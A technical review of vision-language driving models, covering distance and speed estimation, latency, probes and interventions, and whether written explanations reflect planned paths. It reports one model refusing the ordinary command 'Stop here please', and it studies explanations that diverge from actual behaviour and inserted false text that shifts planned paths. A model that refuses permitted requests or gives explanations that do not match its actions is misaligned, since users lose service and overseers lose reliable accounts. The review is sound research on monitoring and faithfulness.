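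Outside driving, recent general models show the same weakness. In *CityToolVQA* (2026), which uses low-altitude views of cities, Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered 52.9% of questions about clock directions but only 6.7% of questions about distances between objects. *DM-KG* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 correctly answered 56.3% of distance questions in a general spatial benchmark. The scenes and scoring differ too much to rank these models against each other.

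### Estimating speed

To estimate another vehicle's speed from a moving car, a model has to separate that vehicle's motion from the car's own. Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, tested ten open VLMs on this task, using up to five nuScenes frames taken half a second apart. They also asked the models for the car's current speed and the speed it should be driving three seconds later. The table compares the best model's average error with that of a program that always gives the same answer.

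| Speed to estimate | Best VLM (km/h) | Constant answer (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle | 10.5 | 11.7 |
| The car, now | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| The car, three seconds later | 10.6 | 10.7 |

Answering 0.7 km/h for every other vehicle worked fairly well because more than half of them were stationary. Assuming that the car would keep its current speed predicted its future speed with an error of only 4.1 km/h.

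Adding frames helped only sometimes, and shuffling the earlier frames usually made little difference. The models therefore seemed to treat the frames as a set of pictures rather than a record of movement. They also gave incompatible answers to differently worded questions. In 15.6% of the five-frame cases, a model either classified a vehicle as stopped while estimating its speed as at least 18 km/h, or classified it as moving at a moderate speed while estimating almost zero.

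Telling the models the car's speed improved their answers about it, but they also relied on false values. When the researchers supplied a speed from the wrong class, the typical score fell well below chance. In a car, a faulty speed signal could therefore override what the cameras show.

### What improves the measurements

A direct remedy is to use separate tools for the measuring. Gholami and colleagues produced the text map by using a detector to find the objects named in the question and a depth estimator to work out their distances, then placing the objects in one coordinate system centred on the car. With this map, InternVL3-8B's average error fell from 27.2 to 8.0 metres. Drawing correct boxes around the objects without supplying a map reduced the error only to 21.0 metres, so finding the objects was not the main problem.

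The last step in building the map uses the pinhole idea to rescale the scene to familiar sizes, such as 1.7 metres for a person. This reduced the error from 10.4 to 8.0 metres, but it could increase the error near a school. If the only reference were the 1.2-metre child at 24 metres, the method would place the child at 34 metres.

With the true positions in the map, the error dropped to 1.3 metres, so most of the remaining error had come from detection and depth estimation, not from the VLM's use of the numbers. *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026) reports a similar result for a VLM that calls measuring tools. Given true object positions, the model scored 0.94 on absolute distance, only 0.03 below a script that called the same tools.

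A separate map also restores something that engineers can check against the street, but the measuring component makes errors of its own. *Pumpire* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested specialist depth models against tape-measured distances, which were much shorter than those that matter in traffic. The best single-image model had an average error of 11% on ordinary scenes and 185% on 24 difficult scenes where the depth camera's own readings were inconsistent.

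Lidar measures distance directly instead of inferring scale from a photograph. In *Offline Vision-Language Navigation with Geometric Goal Localization for Outdoor Environments* (2026), a robot that combined lidar with a VLM had an average error of 0.20 metres, compared with 2.05 metres for a visual method. The average covers only valid measurements, so it doesn't show how often the system failed to produce a valid measurement.

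Training can improve the VLM itself, but one spatial skill may get worse as another improves. Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on worked answers, which raised its distance-range score from 27.7% to 51.4%. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, accurate object locations and consistent reasoning. This raised the score to 69.8%, far above that of the much larger Qwen model, but reduced the front-behind score from 21.6% to 8.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

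*GaugeVLM* (2026) reports that training on preferences between answers improved scores on a benchmark of quantitative spatial questions by up to 18.9 points, compared with 3.0 points from imitating correct answers. For speed, Winter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL to classify other vehicles as stopped, slow or moderate, which raised its score from 30.5% to 71.0%, but its estimates in km/h remained weak. Its score for predicting the car's own future speed rose from 51.4% to 72.4%. With shuffled frames it still scored 72.2%, so the model had hardly learned to use the order of events.

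### GroundAct: keeping positions out of the text

A model can also avoid converting positions into words. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes GroundAct, which has 64 slots for objects in the scene. During training, each slot learns to predict either an object's type and its box on a bird's-eye map, or that the slot is empty. When the model mentions a particular van in its reasoning, it inserts a pointer to the van's slot instead of writing coordinates. The planner reads the same slot and can correct a path that comes too close to the van, though this takes extra computation.

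GroundAct located objects about as well as specialist detectors. It scored 36.0% on mean average precision, a standard detection measure, compared with 33.5% for the best detector tested. When pointing to objects that mattered for the plan, it scored 54.5%, compared with 55.0% for the best detector. The comparison sets a modest standard because the fine-tuned detectors dated from 2021 to 2023 and received one image at a time, while GroundAct normally receives four.

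In open-loop tests on high-risk scenes, 17.7% of the basic model's proposed paths led to a collision within five seconds. The rate fell to 13.6% after training on object positions, 12.0% after adding pointers to the reasoning, and 9.7% after adding path correction. Removing the pointers from the finished system raised the collision rate by 4.5 percentage points. Pointing to the nearest object instead raised it by only 1.4 points, so this simple rule might provide much of the benefit.

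The slots can also become outdated. In one failure, pedestrians were hidden when GroundAct planned its path. They emerged while the car was following that path, and the correction had no slot for them.

### Geometry without words

A wrong answer in metres does not prove that a driving policy lacks the geometry it needs. For a stationary pedestrian straight ahead and a car moving at constant speed, the pinhole relation gives

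$$\text{time to collision}=\frac{h}{\dot h},$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the pedestrian's height in the image grows. The focal length and the pedestrian's real height cancel out. At 34 metres and 50 km/h, the 50-pixel pedestrian grows by about 20 pixels per second, which gives just under 2.5 seconds. A network could learn to brake on this basis and still fail every question about metres. It would have to compare frames in the right order, however, and the VLMs in the speed tests rarely did.

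Winter and colleagues found direct evidence that VLMs can hold more accurate information about a car's speed than their answers reflect. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to estimate the car's speed from the internal values of three VLMs. The probes' average errors were 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, while the VLMs' own answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h.

This is only limited reassurance, because a car already has a speedometer. The car does need to work out the speed of other vehicles, and when probes classified it, the six general models scored only 29% to 50%, with chance at 33%. Probes scored 60.7% on Alpamayo 1.5's internal values, but its verbal answers scored only 29.7%, so a test that relied on those answers would have underestimated what the model had encoded.

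Correct answers can also mislead, because a model that gives them may still plan an unsafe path. Cho and colleagues found cases where the model correctly identified a road user and the relevant facts about the situation, but planned a path that collided with that road user.

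## Timing tests: how long large models take and how far the car travels meanwhile

A well-planned path can still be unsafe if it arrives late. While a model works on the next path, the controller keeps following the last one, so the car does not lose control. But that path is based on earlier camera images, so the car does not react to a pedestrian who stepped out after the cameras took them. Engineers call the time from sensor input to usable output *latency*. Large models have much higher latency than perception networks.

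### Where the time goes

In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) timed Alpamayo 1.5 on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics processor (GPU). One decision took 717 milliseconds. They cut this to 151 milliseconds with a set of shortcuts, also called FlashDrive.

| Stage | What the model does | What lengthens it | Original (ms) | With FlashDrive (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoding | Turns camera frames into tokens | More cameras, more frames, finer images | 87 | 12 |
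| Reading the prompt | Processes all image and text tokens and stores the results | More tokens | 165 | 47 |
| Reasoning | Writes an explanation | A longer explanation | 272 | 45 |
| Path | Refines a rough path in eight steps | More steps, more candidate paths | 193 | 47 |

A larger network slows down whichever stage it runs. Reasoning adds further delay because the model can read thousands of prompt tokens at once but has to write its explanation one token at a time. Alpamayo writes about 56 tokens per second, and its explanations average about 16 tokens. At the same rate, a 100-token explanation would take nearly 1.8 seconds. Asking for six candidate paths instead of one raises Alpamayo's total time from 717 milliseconds to 2.6 seconds.

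FlashDrive speeds up each stage of Alpamayo differently. At each step, Alpamayo processes four successive frames from each of four cameras. Three of each camera's frames carry over from the previous step, so FlashDrive reuses their results and processes only the new frame. For the explanation, a small draft model proposes eight tokens at once and the main model checks them, accepting 5.6 on average. For the path, FlashDrive computes four of the eight refinement steps and reuses earlier results for the other four. It also stores most of the model's numbers at lower precision and reduces the overhead of starting hundreds of small GPU programs.

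In *MindDrive* (2025), Fu, Zhang and colleagues report that a VLA with a small language model takes about 540 milliseconds on average. Image encoding takes about 400 of those, and the two language components take about 50 each. Faster reasoning would therefore save little time in MindDrive, though it would save a good deal in Alpamayo.

### Measured delays

*AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest range of timings. AutoMoT is a VLA that can reuse an earlier reading of the scene while it plans a new path. The table combines these timings with those for Alpamayo and MindDrive, and adds the distance a car travels in each time at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second).

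| System | Hardware | Delay (ms) | Distance at 100 km/h (m) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT, reusing its reading of the scene | RTX 5090 | 37 | 1 | Huang and colleagues |
| AutoMoT, reading the scene every time | RTX 5090 | 117 | 3 | Huang and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | RTX PRO 6000 | 151 | 4 | Li and colleagues |
| SimLingo | RTX 5090 | 430 | 12 | Huang and colleagues |
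| MindDrive | A100 | 540 | 15 | Fu and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | RTX PRO 6000 | 717 | 20 | Li and colleagues |
| RecogDrive | Unclear | 750 | 21 | Fu and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | Jetson Thor | 944 | 26 | Li and colleagues |
| AutoVLA, fast mode | Unknown | 1,072 | 30 | Huang and colleagues |
| ORION | Unclear | 1,106 | 31 | Fu and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Jetson Thor | 3,770 | 105 | Li and colleagues |
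| OpenEMMA | RTX 5090 | 7,683 | 213 | Huang and colleagues |
| AutoVLA, slow mode | Unknown | 10,518 | 292 | Huang and colleagues |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they come from different hardware and set-ups. Alpamayo takes five times as long on Jetson Thor, a compact computer meant for use inside machines, as on the workstation GPU. Even with FlashDrive, it takes almost a second on Thor. The 151-millisecond figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast the model would run in a car without a workstation-class processor.

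Results for the same named model can also disagree. Hu, Huang and colleagues give baseline times of 521 milliseconds for ORION and 443 milliseconds for MindDrive in *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026). MindDrive takes 15% less time than ORION by those figures, but half the time by MindDrive's own. The two groups may have used different versions or settings, which is a good reason not to compare numbers across papers.

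Most of these tests also run the model on a processor that is doing nothing else. Hu and colleagues tried to run ORION in a real vehicle alongside Autoware Universe, an open-source driving stack, but ORION did not fit in the GPU's memory. It ran only after they moved some of its layers to the CPU, which cut its estimated peak GPU memory from 45 to 29 gigabytes. They also found that the vehicle's processor loads varied as different driving functions became active. Delays measured with no other software running are therefore probably shorter than those in a working vehicle.

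### What a delay does to a safe speed

The parked-van example shows what these delays mean in a city street. A pedestrian becomes visible 10 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If $t$ is the delay in seconds before braking starts, the highest speed in metres per second at which the car can still stop is

$$v=8\left(\sqrt{t^2+2.5}-t\right).$$

The half-second reaction assumed earlier gave about 33 km/h. Replacing that half second with a model's latency understates the total delay, because brakes also need time to build up pressure.

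It is also generous because the delay can be almost twice the latency. Suppose a model processes one set of images at a time and starts the next when it has finished. If the pedestrian appears just after the cameras have taken a set, the model must finish computing a path from images that don't show the pedestrian before it starts on images that do.

| Latency (ms) | Safe speed if the pedestrian appears just before the images (km/h) | Safe speed if the pedestrian appears just after (km/h) |
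|---|---|---|
| 151 | 41 | 38 |
| 717 | 29 | 20 |
| 944 | 26 | 17 |
| 3,770 | 9 | 5 |

The system could shorten the second kind of delay by starting on the next images before it finishes the last path. Hu and colleagues do this by letting the GPU begin a new frame while the CPU completes the old one, and they report that ORION's average delay fell from 521 to 408 milliseconds. The car can then update its path more often, but each frame still has to pass through every layer.

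A car that passes parked vans at 30 km/h has less need for a fast response than one that passes them at 50 km/h. Driving more slowly near hidden spaces can partly make up for a slower computer, and vice versa, so engineers should set the requirements for both together.

### Why an average is not enough

*DriveMind* (2025), by Wasif, Moore and colleagues, reports an average step time that no actual step takes. DriveMind trains a driving policy in the CARLA simulator using two vision-language models. An ordinary step takes 9.06 milliseconds. About once in 100 steps, when the scene differs enough from recent ones, the program calls the slower model, which takes 2,975 milliseconds. Wasif and colleagues spread that call over 100 steps, adding 29.75 milliseconds to each, and report 38.81 milliseconds per step, or about 25 steps per second.

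The 39-millisecond step time is an average. If the call to the slow model blocks control, 99 of every 100 steps take 9 milliseconds and the other takes almost three seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres. If the call runs in the background, every step takes about 9 milliseconds, but the slow model's output arrives three seconds after the scene that prompted it. Wasif and colleagues describe a background thread that avoids blocking the main control loop, although their pseudocode places the call in line, before the car chooses its action.

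The background version is more likely, and the difference matters less for DriveMind than it would elsewhere. The slow model writes short descriptions of the current danger and the ideal outcome, which the training program uses to score the policy, not to steer the car. Using the same kind of call to choose an action would be a serious problem, because the call comes when the scene is unfamiliar and a quick response is most valuable.

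FlashDrive may also be slower in unfamiliar scenes. Li and colleagues explain that the draft model guesses well because Alpamayo's explanations are short and follow a template. In a strange scene, the draft model would presumably guess wrong more often. The main model would reject those guesses, so the explanation should not get worse, but it would take longer to generate.

A safety case needs a claim such as "a new path is always ready within 200 milliseconds", which neither an average nor a short test can support. If engineers time 1,000 steps and none misses the deadline, the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence and assuming misses are independent. At 25 steps per second, that is about one miss every 13 seconds. Enforcing a limit is easier than demonstrating one by measurement. For instance, engineers can cap the length of the model's explanation and have a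 simpler planner take over when time runs out, but the safety case then has to cover the simpler planner too.

### Thirty spoken commands

The Talk2Drive experiment also measured average and longest delays. Feakins and colleagues spoke ten commands each for highway, junction and parking scenes, and the language model responded to each command by choosing one of several prepared control scripts. Times in the table cover the whole process, including speech recognition, except where noted. The last column gives the number of times the model chose the same script as a simple keyword rule.

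| Model | Mean (s) | Longest (s) | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 | 4.62 | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 | 4.55 | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 | 5.24 | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.50 (language model only) | 105.07 | 19 of 30 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was by far the fastest on average, but its longest delay was slightly worse than GPT-5.2's. At 50 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in GPT-3.5 Turbo's average time and 64 metres in its longest. It was also the model that refused the request "Stop here please", which Feakins and colleagues discuss under value alignment, separately from latency. But a refusal also delays the stop until somebody tries something else.

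The agreement scores are weak evidence of which model interpreted the commands best. The keyword rule mapped "Please speed up" to a left lane change, and so did all four models. With only 30 commands, the gap between 17 and 21 could easily be due to chance.

The delays are also a poor estimate of how long an onboard planner would take. They include speech recognition, which averaged between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds and made up most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's total. A planner receives camera images instead of speech, so it would not have to wait for a sentence to end. All four models are closed and commercial, so the answers presumably came from a remote server, whose load could explain some of the longest waits.

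Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason before answering are entirely unsuitable for automotive use. Their evidence supports this for Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the configuration they tested, where one answer took 103 seconds, but not as a general rule. Alpamayo also reasons before it acts, and with FlashDrive the reasoning takes 45 milliseconds on a workstation GPU. The difference comes largely from how much a model writes and whether anything limits that amount.

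### Faster designs and what they give up

Leaving out part of the calculation can save time. Alpamayo's first refinement steps settle the broad shape of the path, such as the choice of lane, and the last ones fit it to the road and to what the car can physically do. Li and colleagues found that little changed in the middle steps, so they reused earlier results there. With no other change to the reduced-overhead version, this cut the path stage from 114 to 48 milliseconds. The average error of a single proposed path fell by 0.14 metres, while the error of the best of six rose by 0.04 metres.

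The steps to reuse were chosen using 200 inputs from ten randomly selected drives, which probably contained few emergencies. Some safeguards also operate within these steps. GroundAct checks the developing path against nearby road users at each step, and Seo and Joa's controller adjusts how much weight the reasoning text gets at each step. Skipping steps could give such safeguards fewer chances to correct a bad path, so engineers who use both would need to test them together.

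With all the FlashDrive shortcuts in place, the collision rate in 100 simulated scenes was 15%, compared with 19% for the original model, but the car was in the wrong lane slightly more often. A difference of four scenes is too small to show that FlashDrive is safer. The comparison also can't show whether a quicker response helps unless the simulated traffic keeps moving while the model computes. A simulator can pause traffic until the path is ready, in which case the model's delay doesn't affect the result. Adding a fixed delay to the same model and counting collisions in the same scenes would measure the effect of delay directly.

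Developers can also use a smaller model, often trained to reproduce a larger model's answers, a method called *distillation*. The smaller model can drive worse. In the CARLA results that Fu and colleagues compile, ORION's driving score falls from 77.7 to 72.9 out of 100 when a language model with 0.5 billion parameters replaces one with 7 billion. MindDrive's driving score falls less, from 80.6 to 78.0, when its language model shrinks from 3 billion parameters to 0.5 billion. Its score for obeying traffic signs drops from 68.4 to 57.9, though its overtaking improves.

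However, larger models don't always perform better. Cho and colleagues found that GroundAct, with 3.9 billion parameters, was competitive with the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super and beat it on several measures. Small models can also be slow. DriveMind's three-second call goes to a distilled model with only 256 million parameters, about a fortieth of Alpamayo 1.5's size, and is slow at least partly because the model may generate up to 256 tokens.

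Some designs shrink only the part that produces the path. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a 500-million-parameter path module with a much larger model, which reduced latency to 63.1% of the original. The reduction is modest, presumably because the large model still has to process the scene before the small one can produce a path.

AutoMoT plans without waiting for its large part, a general-purpose VLM with 4 billion parameters. The VLM reads the scene at a lower rate and stores the result, while a smaller part plans from current camera and lidar data and the latest stored result. When both run at every step, the VLM takes 80 milliseconds and the smaller part takes 37. Huang and colleagues report 37 milliseconds when the car reuses a stored result, because they count the VLM's time as zero. That is a fair figure for how quickly the path can respond to something the smaller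 part recognises by itself, but not for how long the system needs to understand something new. The 80 milliseconds seem to cover only reading the scene, not writing out any reasoning about it.

The stored reading can therefore be out of date. Huang and colleagues measured the harm on recorded nuScenes drives by making the reading one second old. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's rose only from 0.322 to 0.324 metres. The model chose both the right speed change and the right direction 53.1% of the time, down from 53.5%.

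This result is less reassuring than it looks. The same paper lists a score of 0.35 metres for Ego-MLP, a small network that plans from the car's own motion without seeing the road. That is within three centimetres of AutoMoT's score, so the measure can hardly show whether old information is dangerous. Most seconds of driving also resemble the one before, so the seconds in which something changes have little effect on the average.

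Most of the harm would occur when the fast part depends on the slow one. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, AutoMoT's smaller part has current images and may react in time. But if a police officer's signal changes from "go" to "stop", the smaller part may have current images of the officer and still rely on a stored interpretation that was correct a second ago. At 50 km/h, the car covers 14 metres in that second. The log would then contain a sensible reason for entering the junction, and an engineer would have to compare timestamps to see that it was out of date.

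## Probes and interventions: what internal representations and stated reasons reveal

Timestamps can show that a logged reason was out of date. Showing that a reason affected the path is harder, even when the reason was current and correct. Decoded maps raise the same problem. A jointly trained network need not store "pedestrian at 20 metres" in a directly readable form, and even when an added decoder shows the pedestrian correctly on a map, the planner may not use that information.

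A *probe* tests whether a simple model can read a piece of information from a network's internal values. Probes have estimated the car's speed from VLMs' internal values, for example. An *intervention* changes an internal value and runs the rest of the network to see whether the path changes, which tests whether the network uses the information.

### Why readable information may go unused

Suppose a very small network reduces each scene to two numbers. The first, $p$, is 1 if a pedestrian is in the lane and 0 otherwise. The second, $b$, is 1 if the car was already braking a moment ago and 0 otherwise. The planner sets the target speed in km/h:

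$$v=30\,(1-b).$$

A probe would detect the pedestrian with 100% accuracy, because $p$ is one of the internal values. But changing $p$ from 1 to 0 has no effect on $v$. If a pedestrian steps out while the car is travelling steadily, $b$ is 0 and the car continues at 30 km/h.

Interventions on real networks are harder to interpret. A network may store the pedestrian's position in several places, so erasing one copy may not change the planned path. A large edit may also produce internal values that no real scene would produce, and this alone may change the path. Good experiments therefore include control edits that should have no effect.

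The location of the edit also matters. Deleting a pedestrian from UniAD's displayed tracks would not affect the path, because the planner doesn't read the display. To change the path, the engineer would have to edit the pedestrian's query, or the occupancy grid that the final optimiser reads.

Cho and colleagues ran such a test on GroundAct. Removing its object pointers raised the collision rate, so the pointers do influence the path, but only through a correction step. The basic planner still receives the whole scene, and the system skips the correction if the reasoning points to no valid object.

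### Probing and editing driving networks

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied both tools to an imitation-learning policy, a reinforcement-learning policy and a traffic-prediction model called SMART. All three received data about surrounding vehicles directly instead of camera images, so the study covers prediction and planning but not perception. The researchers divided the car's surroundings into 64 cells and trained probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They also trained probes on the raw inputs to check whether a good score meant only that the answer was easy to read from the input.

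The policies' internal values revealed more about other vehicles' future positions than the raw inputs did. In the imitation policy, this advantage stopped growing at about 10,000 training scenes. More training data helped the policies ignore distant vehicles, but they still formed predictions about the critical vehicle too late in near-collisions. A driving score can hide this weakness, since the reinforcement-learning policy still covered 99% of the distance to its goals on average.

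Jeon and colleagues then replaced wrong internal predictions with correct ones. In one scene, two cars were driving straight, side by side. The policy mispredicted the other car's movement, and its own plan curved off course. Correcting the prediction moved the plan back toward a straight line, which is good evidence that the plan depends on the prediction. But the researchers read the plan with another probe, so the result describes the network's internal plan, not how the car would have driven.

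Probes can find only what researchers think to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* searches more broadly by rewriting a network's densely mixed values as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Ideally, each entry, or feature, stands for one recognisable thing, such as a red light. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied this method to planners that score many candidate paths. They measured the effect of feature $i$ on score $h$, which might be the score for obeying traffic lights, by setting the feature to its average value and recording how much the score changed across $N$ examples:

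$$E_{i,h}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|s_{n}-s'_{n}\bigr|.$$

$s_n$ is score $h$ for example $n$ before the edit, and $s'_n$ is the same score after it. A feature with a large $E_{i,h}$ affects the score, whatever name the researchers give it. Suppressing features associated with faulty behaviour made the model better at avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and staying on the drivable area, without retraining. The names are less certain than the effects, because they rely partly on the examples that activate a feature most strongly. A feature named "red light" might also respond to brake lights.

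*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) studies a simple single-camera planner by editing both its input images and its internal features. Some features responded when the researchers changed a traffic light or a stop sign in the image. Turning individual features up or down predictably changed the planned braking, curvature or sideways movement. If a car rolled past a stop sign, engineers could use these methods to check whether the feature for the sign was active and whether it normally makes the car brake, which they could not learn from a log of unlabelled numbers.

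### Copying the car's own motion

The small network above relied on the car's earlier braking instead of the pedestrian. Researchers call this *causal confusion*, which occurs when a policy trained by imitation responds to something that accompanies the right action rather than to the reason for it.

A policy that makes this mistake can still score well on recorded driving. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds and the network plans ten times a second. A policy that always repeats the recorded car's last action is wrong in the first frame and right in the other 29, or 97% of the time. When the policy drives by itself, no human starts the braking, so it keeps repeating its own last action and never slows down. Some planners score well on recorded tests without using cameras, which shows how much these tests can miss.

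Jeon and colleagues looked for a related error by randomly removing surrounding vehicles from simulated scenes. This should make driving easier, but the policies drove worse. The researchers conclude that the policies still relied partly on irrelevant vehicles. The policies may instead have driven worse because the emptier scenes were less familiar.

*CausalVAD* (2026) tries to remove misleading correlations from VAD, a jointly trained planner, by adding a correction to its perception, prediction and planning stages. On recorded nuScenes drives, the average path error fell by 27% to 0.54 metres and the collision rate by 75%. These large improvements do not show that the planner stopped relying on the wrong cues. Ego-MLP, which has no view of the road, had an even lower path error of 0.35 metres, though the two figures may average the error differently.

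A more direct test would keep the images fixed and change the motion history. An engineer could show the network a pedestrian ahead, together with the motion history of a car that had not begun to brake. If the planned braking disappears, the network has been copying the history.

### Does the written reason change the path?

A VLA's explanation can match its path without affecting it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, points out that some models produce both from the same visual features. If those features indicate a pedestrian, the text mentions one and the car slows, even if the planner never uses the text.

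Manalu and colleagues tested this by editing the explanations of four VLAs while leaving the images alone. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, inserted a decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision, or negated it with a template. Because some models may react to any change of wording, they also paraphrased each explanation and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. The table gives the remaining average change in the path, in metres, and its last column gives the change when they blanked the cameras instead. ORION's results come from nuScenes scenes, and the others from Nvidia's own driving recordings.

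| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | <0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 reacted consistently to meaning, but even rewriting the decision changed its path only about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. Manalu and colleagues call this weak coupling. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, though, and changing "nudge right" to "nudge left" should move the path only slightly. A fairer test would compare the change in the path with the change the new text describes.

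Averages can also hide rare but important effects. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text hardly changed its average path, yet Seo and Joa recorded more at-fault collisions when they removed the text's influence.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues tested whether inserting text into Alpamayo 1.5 changed its planned path in the direction the text implied. On an empty city road in CARLA, false text about a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 metres on average. False text about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the false text about a car continued for 5.9 seconds, the vehicle ended up 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. As a control, the researchers reinserted the model's own text by the same method, and the predicted path did not change. The simulator's unfamiliar images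 probably exaggerate these effects.

ORION's text can change its planned path, but not through what the text means. ORION had looked more trustworthy because its stated intention to speed up, slow down or keep its speed matched its action 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. The researchers then took an explanation that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout a drive on the empty road. It shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words shuffled into nonsense had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

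In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with texts that called for incompatible actions, and its path stayed the same. This seems to contradict the Alpamayo result above, but they did this in only one scene, and in Nguyen, Guo and colleagues' tests false text also had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Most likely, Alpamayo 1.5 uses its text in some scenes and ignores it in others, depending partly on how clear the images are.

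Across 13 models, accuracy on questions about causes had almost no correlation with path error ($r=-0.1$). For example, UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but ranked seventh on the questions. This is a good reason not to use question-answering scores as evidence of safe planning, but it does not show whether any particular model uses its own reasoning.

### When the text and the path disagree

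An explanation that has no effect on the path could still be useful if it described the path correctly. Manalu and colleagues tested this in scenes where a model said it would move left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 nuScenes scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance.

The Alpamayo figure may exaggerate the problem because the researchers judged direction by which side of the car's initial heading the path ended on. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up to the right. Yu, Feng and Elbaum found that automatic checks of Alpamayo 1.5's text against its path were more accurate when the path was measured relative to the lane. The checks' $F_1$ score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the language model doing the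 checking.

When Yu, Feng and Elbaum manually compared the 100 explanations they had judged reliable with the paths, 26 paths still did not match. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Treating every mismatch as an alarm would have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths and raised 19 false alarms. A real monitor would do worse, because it would have to find the mismatches automatically and would also receive unreliable explanations.

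This kind of alarm can work even if the text doesn't cause the path, as long as mismatches between the two are strongly enough associated with danger. Engineers can measure that association directly.

### The dispute over transparency

Priyadershi and Frtunikj, two Nvidia engineers, argue in *Lost in Fog* (2026) that people can question and audit a model that gives its reasons, and can therefore trust it more than a planner that gives none. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images in 1,996 scenes and compared Alpamayo-R1's output with what it produced from the clean images. The path deviated by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These figures appear to combine the deviations at all 64 points of the path, which would make the typical gap at one point roughly 2.7 metres when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when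 it did not.

The result supports using a changed explanation as a warning sign. It doesn't show that the explanation caused the change in the planned path, because the same degraded images also reached the planner directly. The warning is noisy. Darkening the images changed 39% of explanations but added only 0.05 metres to the average path error, and the researchers counted a one-word difference as a change. A car on the road would also have no clean image to compare with.

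Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, answer that reasoning can be *functional* (it improves driving) without being *faithful* (it reveals how the model chose its action). In 200 samples, they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the explanations stayed the same or got worse. Marco Pavone, one of the paper's senior authors, works at both Stanford and Nvidia, so the dispute also exists within Nvidia, which makes Alpamayo.

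Foutter and colleagues define strict faithfulness by intervention. If someone changes a stated decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and the model must have no way to recover the original path directly from the images. They also trained a critic that checks whether each step of an explanation fits the scene, the previous step and the path. Rewarding a driving model for passing these checks made it 1.6 times as responsive to edited images of rare situations as a leading model. The researchers acknowledge that passing does not prove faithfulness, since a model can write a consistent explanation and calculate its path some other way.

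A plausible explanation can lead reviewers to end an investigation too early. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 generated an explanation that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. After Manalu and colleagues erased the truck from the images, its explanation changed to nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. An investigator who saw only the first explanation would probably have attributed the path to the truck.

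Strict faithfulness would not make a car safe either. If a faithful model wrote "the road is clear", it would ignore a pedestrian in plain view. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because errors in the text become dangerous if the text controls the path, but the text is a poor explanation if it does not.

### What would make an explanation safety evidence

An explanation is better judged by whether it correctly reports what affected the path. A speedometer doesn't make a car move, but its reading is useful because it follows the car's speed. An explanation could be useful in the same way, even if the text and the path both came from the images and the text had no effect on the path.

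Engineers could test whether a model's stated reasons match what affects its driving by removing objects from the images. If the stated reason for slowing is a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian should stop the car from slowing. Removing an object that the explanation doesn't mention should leave the path unchanged. CausalDriveBench could supply suitable objects, because its labels separate objects that affect the car's current motion from those that are merely visible. To test decoded maps in the same way, an engineer could edit the internal values so that the decoded pedestrian moves two metres to the left, then check whether the path responds as it would to a real pedestrian there.

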